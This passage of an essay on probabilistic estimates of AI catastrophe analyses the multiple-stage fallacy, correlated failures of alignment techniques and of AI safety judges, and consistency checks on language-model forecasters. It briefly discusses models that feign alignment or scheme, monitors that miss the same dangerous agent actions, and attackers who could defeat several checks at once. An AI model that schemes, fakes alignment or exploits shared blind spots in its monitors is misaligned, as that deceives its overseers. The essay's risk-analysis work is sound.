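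Ten reviewers have figures for all six premises, if we include Soares with his combined estimates divided up. Suppose a reader gives each of the ten an equal chance of being right. The correct method is to multiply each reviewer's own six figures and average the ten results, which gives 17.7%. Averaging the ten answers to each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 7.8%. This second method is wrong because it weights the reviewers equally at every premise, even though the truth of the earlier premises would favour the reviewers who expected them to be true. For example, the average probability of disempowerment is 58%, but it rises to 82% when we weight each reviewer by the probability they gave to the four premises before it.

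The 17.7% is not a good estimate of the risk, because weighting the reviewers equally is arbitrary and about two-thirds of the figure comes from two of them, Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo. But the comparison shows that averaging a panel's answers stage by stage can cut its combined estimate by more than half, even if every member has conditioned correctly.

### The argument from logical induction

The LessWrong writer also gave a formal reason to expect conditional probabilities to rise, based on logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as they find proofs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that a reasoner could easily come to believe everything provable in the end, by giving every statement a probability of 0 until a proof turned up and 1 afterwards. But if a fast program produces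 a list of provable statements, a logical inductor learns the pattern and gives later statements on the list a probability close to 1 well before a slow search would prove them.

The other ingredient is a theorem in *Logical Induction* (2016). Suppose a fast program produces a list of statements, ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃ and so on, that are consistent with the inductor's axioms. If we condition the inductor on the first statement, then the first two, and so on, the result is again a logical inductor, but for a larger theory that has every statement on the list as an additional axiom. In the larger theory each statement is trivially provable. So the inductor learns to expect them, and as n grows,

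P(ψₙ₊₁ | ψ₁ and ψ₂ and … and ψₙ) → 1.

This holds even if the statements are logically independent and the inductor initially assigned each a low probability. In effect, it learns that the process that produced the list is reliable without learning why. The writer compares this to a trader who bets against the market on Microsoft, Walmart and Pfizer on successive days and loses each time. Even if the reasons for the three bets were unrelated, the trader should hesitate before betting against the market on Boeing.

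The theorem describes what happens in the long run and doesn't specify how soon the probabilities get close to 1. Carlsmith's list has only six premises, and a person, not a simple program, chose them. The argument applies equally to lists of things that must go right. If humanity met the first several of Soares's requirements for survival, the same reasoning would lead us to expect it to meet the next. The result makes rising conditional probabilities reasonable for either side's list, but it doesn't determine whether a particular figure should be 60% or 95%.

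### Whether alignment techniques fail together

Dependence between safeguards is easier to investigate, because researchers can compare how the safeguards work. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines the hope that several imperfect alignment techniques will together make AI safe. A single technique with a 1% chance of failing leaves a 1% risk. Ten independent techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, would all fail only once in ten billion times. But if the ten always failed together, the risk would be 10%, which is worse than relying on the single technique.

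Very small products like this one are especially sensitive to dependence between the events. Suppose there is a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all ten techniques, and that otherwise they fail independently at a rate that keeps each one's overall chance of failure at 10%. The correlation between any two failures is then only 0.09, but the chance that all ten techniques fail is 1%, a hundred million times what it would be if they failed independently.

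To look for such conditions, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven "failure modes", meaning conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Their analysis of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training favours what they rate highly, found five:

- AI becomes far more capable than its human raters, or improves in sudden jumps.
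- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Models behave well in training but generalise dangerously to new situations.

The table counts how many of these five conditions also threaten each of the other techniques.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions shared with human feedback |
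|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | An AI rates outputs using written principles | 5 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 5 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 4 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results | 1 or 2 |
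| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 0 or 1 |

The last two counts are uncertain. In their summary table, Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as not vulnerable to pretended alignment, but in their discussion they say it may be. They also waver over whether Scientist AI would stay safe at very high levels of capability.

On this analysis, human feedback has five weaknesses, and adding AI feedback and weak-to-strong training covers none of them. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since dangerous generalisation is the only condition that threatens both. Iterated amplification and Scientist AI share least with human feedback, but they are expensive or likely to produce less capable systems, so competing companies have little reason to use them. Competition could therefore be a common cause of failure even among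 techniques that work in very different ways, by keeping the most distinctive ones out of use.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they assign no probabilities. Two techniques vulnerable to the same condition won't necessarily both fail when it arises, and the condition may be unlikely. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring and safety testing, which might catch failures that all seven techniques allow.

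Even so, their findings bear on Bentham's Bulldog's estimate. He gives other alignment methods a 70% chance of working if ordinary training fails. If those methods are similar to ordinary training, the conditions that made it fail would probably make them more likely to fail too. Lowering his 70% to 40% would double his probability of catastrophe, from 2.6% to 5.2%.

### Measured dependence between AI systems

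Nobody can yet measure how alignment techniques fail on superintelligent systems. But researchers have measured whether existing AI models make the same mistakes as each other, which matters because developers increasingly use AI to check other AI.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If that continues, AI checkers will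 become less independent as people rely on them more.

Later experiments tested models acting as judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), errors by leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42 on one benchmark, about the same as the 0.40 among models in Google's Gemini family. Using a second judge from another provider therefore added little independence, although combining leading models with weaker open ones added more.

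*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges. By a standard formula, nine votes with an average correlation of r carry as much information as 9 / (1 + 8r) independent votes, or about 2.2 here. All nine judges were right on 29% of the questions and wrong on 5.1%, or 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one question. Dependence made both unanimous success and unanimous failure common, as it does in the model with five events. A correlation of about 0.4 is close to that in the 80% and 20% row of the earlier table, where all five events occur together about five times as often as they would if independent.

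Combining safeguards that work differently can block many more dangerous actions than combining similar ones. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks meant to block dangerous actions by AI agents. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, almost exactly what independence predicts. A safeguard's performance on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to others. For example, improving the rules so that they missed a fifth fewer cases on their own added nothing to a group of three judges, because the judges together already caught everything the new rules caught.

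Yang's result has two limits. Nobody adapted the dangerous actions to get past the checks, and an attacker who did might defeat the rules and the judges at once. The rules and the judges were also noticeably less independent on a collection of actions from outside the project, where every check missed most cases.

It is also unclear why the judges fail together. They may reason in the same way, or some cases may be hard for any judge. Yang attributed between 32% and 62% of the dependence to shared difficulty, depending on the method. The same question arises with human work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separate programmers wrote software to the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes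 in the same hard places. The cause doesn't change the chance of joint failure, but it does affect the remedy, since a more varied set of judges won't help with cases that every judge gets wrong.

### When the evidence for safety is correlated

Dependence can also mislead people who decide whether a system is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which AI systems do much of the research on whether their successors are safe. In one example, an AI writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). If the papers are independent, together they show that scheming is very unlikely. But if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, the danger may be much greater than it looks.

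As an invented example, suppose the probability that a model is scheming starts at 50%, and each paper's results are twice as likely if it isn't. Ten independent papers would reduce the probability to about 0.1%. But suppose the papers all rely on one theory and, even after reading them, there is a 20% chance that the theory is false and their results aren't evidence either way. The probability of scheming is then 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or about 10%. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would barely change this estimate, but testing the theory could change it a lot.

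Bowkis and colleagues expect such links to be harder to find in research done by AIs than in research done by humans, because the AIs may share training data and even weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). They also warn that the papers in a group can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated.

Events can be independent in every pair and still depend on one another as a group. Suppose we toss two fair coins and consider the events that the first lands heads, that the second lands heads, and that the two match. Each has a probability of 50%, and any two of them are independent. But if the first two occur, the third must, so all three occur together 25% of the time, twice the 12.5% that independence would give. If we replace "the coins match" with "the coins differ", every pair is still independent, but all three can never occur together. The pairwise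 correlations are the same in both cases, so an estimator who checked every pair could still be badly wrong about the probability that all the events occur.

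## How the chosen form changes the numbers people give

Someone whose probabilities were perfectly consistent would reach the same estimate in either form. But people who judge each event separately get each one slightly wrong, and how those errors combine can depend on the number of events and whether "and" or "or" joins them. When people judge a compound event as a whole, they tend to overestimate conjunctions and underestimate disjunctions. Splitting the event into parts can produce the opposite errors.

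### Silver's six stages

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump would have to get through, from an early "free-for-all" to the party convention, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 74%, while Silver's figures implied 25% for the two remaining stages.

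Yudkowsky used this example to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone breaks an event into many stages, multiplies their probabilities and gets a number that is much too small. He describes three faults:

1. The estimator multiplies overall probabilities instead of conditional ones. Even people who know they should condition on the earlier stages seldom adjust far enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing it happen.
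2. The estimator ignores alternatives. If there is another way to reach a later stage, some of the listed events aren't required.
3. People prefer probabilities near the middle, so a long enough list makes anything look improbable. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to add stages.

Yudkowsky attributes Silver's estimate mainly to the first fault and doesn't think the second mattered much. He infers from the market price that Trump had roughly a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning the convention. He notes that those figures would have sounded overconfident without a market to point to.

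Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky allows that a low initial estimate may have been reasonable. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the two estimates used different information. In August, Silver had to average over every way Trump might pass the first four stages, including narrow escapes. By March, traders knew how he had passed them. Raising the combined chance of passing the last two stages to 74% also lifts the original estimate only from 1.6% to 4.6%, so a much higher forecast would have needed better odds in the early stages too.

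Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reported. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* argues that forecasters could have recognised Trump as a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and January 2016, and that the six-stage theory had committed Silver's website to the wrong path. On that account, part of the problem was that the forecasters revised their list too slowly as evidence came in.

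### What middling answers do to a long list

In his comments on Carlsmith's report, Soares gives the arithmetic behind the third fault. If people answer about 50% to every question, a conjunction of n steps comes out near 1 in 2ⁿ, and a disjunction near (2ⁿ − 1) in 2ⁿ. With six steps, that is 1.6% for the conjunction and 98.4% for the disjunction, whatever the subject.

Much smaller errors have a similar effect. Suppose an estimator moves every probability a fifth of the way towards 50%, so that 95% becomes 86%. The table shows the results for two events when the estimator divides each one into equally probable parts and estimates the probability of each part given the correct condition. The first event has a true probability of 80% and happens only if every step occurs. The second has a true probability of 20% and can happen by any of several routes.

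| Number of parts | Estimate for the 80% event (all steps required) | Estimate for the 20% event (any route is enough) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 26% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 48% | 52% |
| 10 | 29% | 71% |
| 20 | 10% | 90% |

The last column shows the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists many routes to an outcome, slightly overestimates the probability of each and ends up with a total that is much too large. Few people do this with explicit numbers. More often, people say that the case for catastrophe is disjunctive, name some routes and leave readers to form an impression of the total. This makes the error harder to catch because there are no figures to check.

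Negating the list doesn't remove this bias. Someone who gives 50% to "alignment fails" will also give 50% to "alignment succeeds", so the total stays the same. To get a different number from this person, we would have to change which outcome we break into requirements, as Soares did when he replaced Carlsmith's conditions for catastrophe with conditions for survival.

Negating the claims does change the answers of people who are sceptical of every claim they read. Carlsmith wrote his "positive" version for these readers. Suppose someone gives 40% to any claim. Six requirements for catastrophe then produce a risk of 0.4⁶, or 0.4%. If we ask about six reasons for survival, each gets 40%, so each fails with a probability of 60%, and the risk is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. Someone who tends to agree with claims and gives them all 60% would produce a risk of 4.7% with the requirements for catastrophe and 0.4%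 with the reasons for survival.

Knowing about the problem doesn't fully protect people from it. Soares knew about it and still gave a lower total for the longer list in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

### In defence of multiplying stages

The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying the conditional probabilities of stages can't itself be a fallacy. If the product is wrong, either at least one of those probabilities is wrong or the estimator has treated an optional stage as a required one. A commenter on *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a repost of Yudkowsky's text, complained that the name could refer either to the mistakes Yudkowsky lists or to any analysis in stages.

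Yudkowsky objects to this style of reasoning itself, not just to the mistakes people make with it. He says he has never used it and advises others not to. Carlsmith accepts that such mistakes are a real danger. But in a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he doesn't think the solution is to stop breaking claims into parts, because an undivided claim can hide how much it assumes.

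Jeff Kaufman gives the fullest defence in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them) would work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had conditioned each probability on the earlier stages going well, as he had explained in a footnote. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business assumed that society hadn't collapsed. He had left out alternative routes because he thought only one was at all likely. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, saying he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up.

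Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine having already seen several surprising successes. A comment under Yudkowsky's post shows why. Kaufman's figures gave about a 3% chance that a person would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that happened, one explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival more likely. Someone making the estimate would have to look for such explanations and adjust about 30 probabilities to fit.

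He also gave an example in which multiplying stages works well. Businesses routinely predict what share of potential customers will complete a purchase by estimating the share who get through each step, which he says works much better than guessing the final share directly. But a business has a large advantage over someone estimating AI risk, because it can count how many of the customers who reached one step went on to the next. It can therefore measure its conditional probabilities, whereas Silver, Kaufman and Carlsmith had to imagine theirs.

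### Harms against Bentham's Bulldog

In 2026, Harms accused Bentham's Bulldog of committing all three faults in his five-stage estimate of a 2.6% chance of catastrophe. Shapira, in *Doom Debates*, also challenged the estimate as a possible multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog had expected the objection. He noted that his probabilities were conditional and that people can also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. He thought his stages were less closely connected than Silver's, because a candidate who has passed three stages will probably pass the rest, while a misaligned AI that gives no warning might still fail to kill everyone.

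Harms replies that calling a probability conditional doesn't make it so. His best evidence is that Bentham's Bulldog counts some reasons for optimism twice. The second stage gives ordinary training a 70% chance of aligning AIs, and the third gives other methods a 70% chance if that training fails. But the reasons for the third stage's figure include directing the AIs' drives through reinforcement learning and training them in many environments. The third stage assumes that training of that sort has already failed.

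This is an error about evidence, but splitting alignment into two stages made it easier to make. Harms suggests merging the stages, which would give alignment a 91% chance overall. If Bentham's Bulldog would also say 91% when asked a single question about alignment, his two answers are at least consistent. If he would say 80%, splitting the question has made him more optimistic, and his estimate of catastrophe should be 5.8%.

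One of Harms's criticisms rested on a misreading. A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog probably used "reinforcement learning from human feedback" as shorthand for current alignment methods in general. Harms accepted this and added a note that much of his criticism of the second stage might fail. The correction makes the first 70% easier to defend but the second 70% harder, because failure at the second stage now rules out more methods and leaves fewer for the third.

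The objection that the 2.6% estimate ignores alternatives is more about which outcome it covers than about whether it is written as a conjunction or a disjunction. Harms points to misuse and gradual disempowerment, while Bentham's Bulldog gives a separate 8% estimate for other AI catastrophes. Adding the two figures gives a total risk of about 10.6% if they don't overlap. Leaving out the other catastrophes doesn't make the 2.6% wrong as an estimate of the outcome it was meant to cover.

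On the third charge, Harms objects to a remark that "the outside view on each step" leaves considerable uncertainty. He thinks the remark relies on the kind of general impression that produced the 99% for 2093 in his year-by-year example. This is a fair criticism of the reason given. But to show that 70%, 70% and 60% are too close to the middle, Harms needs arguments about AI that support more extreme figures.

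He offers some, but he also uses the method he is criticising. He says that for people to stop a dangerous AI in time, the AI has to be scary, and people have to notice, band together, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. Five steps at 80% each multiply to 33%, so Harms calls the original 60% "insanely overconfident". Yet five steps at 90% multiply to 59%. The steps also depend on one another, since people who have banded together against an AI must already have noticed it. Harms makes a stronger, substantive point when he argues that governments might respond to an AI disaster by shutting down private research and racing one another to build the technology themselves.

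The table shows how much each of these changes would matter, using the same illustrative 80% for alignment.

| Change to the five-stage estimate | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| One alignment stage at 80% instead of two that imply 91% | 5.8% |
| Stopping the AIs in time at 33% instead of 60% | 4.4% |
| Both of these | 9.7% |
| Original stages, plus 8% for other AI catastrophes | about 10.6% |

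Harms would prefer just two stages, whether people build superintelligence and, if they do, whether it turns out fine. Bentham's Bulldog's figures give a 2.9% chance of catastrophe if people build it. Harms considers anyone below 5% on that question overconfident or uninformed. But he also says catastrophes from misuse should count, and adding even half of the separate 8% would bring the figure to about 7%. Much of the apparent disagreement about method therefore comes from which catastrophes each man counts.

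### Asking people about the whole and the parts

Splitting an event into parts can change people's answers even when nobody is arguing for a conclusion. In an experiment reported in *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students to estimate the probability of different causes of death for a randomly chosen person who had died in the United States the year before. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave an average of 58%. When the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average answers added up to 73%.

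The true figure was over 90%, so splitting brought the students closer to it. Splitting unnatural causes into accidents, homicide and others also raised the total, but the students' estimates for unnatural causes were already far too high. So listing the ways an outcome could happen can make it seem more likely, whether or not people had underestimated it. Students guessing at causes of death are very different from specialists estimating AI risk, but a list of ways to die or ways to survive could likewise make the listed outcome seem more likely.

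*Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the closest thing to a test on AI risk itself. Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, to assess Carlsmith's six premises, first alone and later with discussion on a shared platform. Their final median answers were 80% for feasibility, 90% for incentives, 58% for alignment being much harder, 25% for great damage, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for that being an existential catastrophe. These multiply to 0.2%, but the group's overall estimate that all six premises are true was 1%, five times as high.

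Medians can produce such a gap even if every forecaster multiplies correctly, as averages did with Carlsmith's earlier reviewers, so what looks like the multiple-stage fallacy here may not be. Suppose three people judge two premises. One gives 90% and 10%, another gives 10% and 90%, and the third gives 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. The three people's own products are 9%, 9% and 4%, with a median of 9%.

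The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070, which they thought 40% likely. Together, these figures imply a risk of at least 2.4%. That is more than double the 1%, but it covers another 130 years and defines the danger differently, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the wording.

The survey asked forecasters whether the product of their six answers differed from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. Carlsmith's summary doesn't report how they answered that question.

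In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland worried that how Carlsmith divided up the risk would bias readers towards low estimates. If it did, a preference for middling answers can't be the main reason for the superforecasters' 1%, because answering 50% to every question would have given 1.6%. Their total is low mainly because they thought disempowerment was very unlikely even after AI had caused a trillion dollars of damage. They may have failed to fully imagine a world where AI had already done that much harm, which would be the first fault Yudkowsky identified, or they may have had good reasons to expect a recovery.

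### Consistency tests on AI forecasters

Researchers can test the effect of form more thoroughly on language models than on people, because a model can answer thousands of related questions without seeing its earlier answers. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, took questions from prediction markets and news articles, generated logically related versions, and asked models for a probability on each question separately. They counted answers as a violation if they were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its negation.

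The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, violated some of these rules.

| Change to the question | What consistency requires | Violations on market questions | Violations on news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Both wordings get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| "Not" | An event and its negation add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| "And" | The conjunction stays within the Fréchet bounds | 24% | 23% |
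| "Or" | The disjunction stays within the Fréchet bounds | 48% | 48% |
| Chain rule, two events | P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |
| Chain rule, three events | The same for three events | 30% | 54% |

In the first two rows, negating a question caused about as many violations as rewording it, so much of the inconsistency may have been random variation between answers rather than an effect of logical form.

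The gap between "and" and "or" is harder to interpret. For any two events, the Fréchet bounds allow a range of the same width for both. But when the two probabilities add up to less than 100%, the lower bound for "and" is zero, so an answer can only be too high, while an answer for "or" can be too high or too low. If most of the questions concerned fairly unlikely events, "or" would produce more violations even if the model handled both words equally well. The counts also don't separate answers that were too high from those that were too low, so they can't show whether the model tended to underestimate long conjunctions. The model broke the chain rule less often with three events than with two.

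Models that broke the two-event chain rule more badly also made worse forecasts, with a correlation of 0.92 on market questions and 0.71 on news questions. For the "not" rule, the correlation was 0.60 on market questions but −0.36 on news questions. Some of the relationship between consistency and accuracy arises because better models are better at both.

Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted its answers until they were consistent with each other. This reduced violations of the rule the system was applying, but it didn't reliably reduce violations of other rules or make the forecasts more accurate. A forecaster who knew nothing and answered 50% to every question would still pass the tests for rewording and "not" perfectly. All these models are much weaker than those of late 2026, so current violation rates may be quite different.

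### Checking an estimate in both forms

An estimator can run a small version of these tests on their own numbers:

1. Estimate the probability of catastrophe directly, and write it down before making any list.
2. Estimate each stage of the chain that leads to catastrophe, assuming that the earlier stages have occurred.
3. Some days later, without looking at those answers, estimate the chance that each stage goes well under the same assumptions.
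4. Compare the two sets of answers stage by stage, and revise any pair that doesn't add up to 100%.
5. Merge neighbouring stages, estimate the merged stage directly, and compare the answer with the product of the separate ones.
6. Compare the revised total with the direct estimate from the first step.

Suppose an estimator starts with a direct estimate of 20% and uses a chain of four stages.

| Stage | First answer: it goes badly | Later answer: it goes well | Revised: it goes badly |
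|---|---|---|---|
| People build AIs that could seize power | 60% | 30% | 65% |
| Ordinary training fails to align them | 50% | 35% | 60% |
| Other methods fail too | 50% | 40% | 55% |
| People don't stop them in time | 40% | 45% | 50% |

The first set of answers gives a 6% chance of catastrophe and the second gives an 85% chance of survival, which add up to 91% instead of 100%. If the estimator sold two tickets at these prices, one paying a dollar if there was a catastrophe and the other paying a dollar if there wasn't, they would collect 91 cents and owe a dollar either way. Each pair in the table falls short of 100% by 10 or 15 points, which suggests that the estimator doubts whatever claim they are asked about. The revised figures multiply to 10.7%.

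In the fourth step, an answer the estimator gave with a specific reason in mind deserves more weight than a guess, so the revision shouldn't be a mechanical average of the two.

Writing the list in both forms can't reveal a preference for middling answers, so the estimator also needs the fifth step. The revised figures imply a 33% chance that ordinary training and other methods both fail. Suppose the estimator gives a 45% chance of failure when asked about alignment as a single question. With the second stage at 60%, the third would have to be 75% instead of 55% to match. If the estimator agrees that a failure of ordinary training would be a strong sign that alignment is hard, 75% may be the better figure, which would raise the total to 14.6%. Otherwise, the estimator needs to lower the 45%.

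That leaves a gap between 14.6% and the original 20%. The estimator may have been thinking of misuse when answering the first question, in which case the two figures describe different outcomes and needn't match. Otherwise, the chain may be missing a route, or the 20% may have been a poor guess. If the estimator can't tell which, reporting both numbers is more honest than choosing one.
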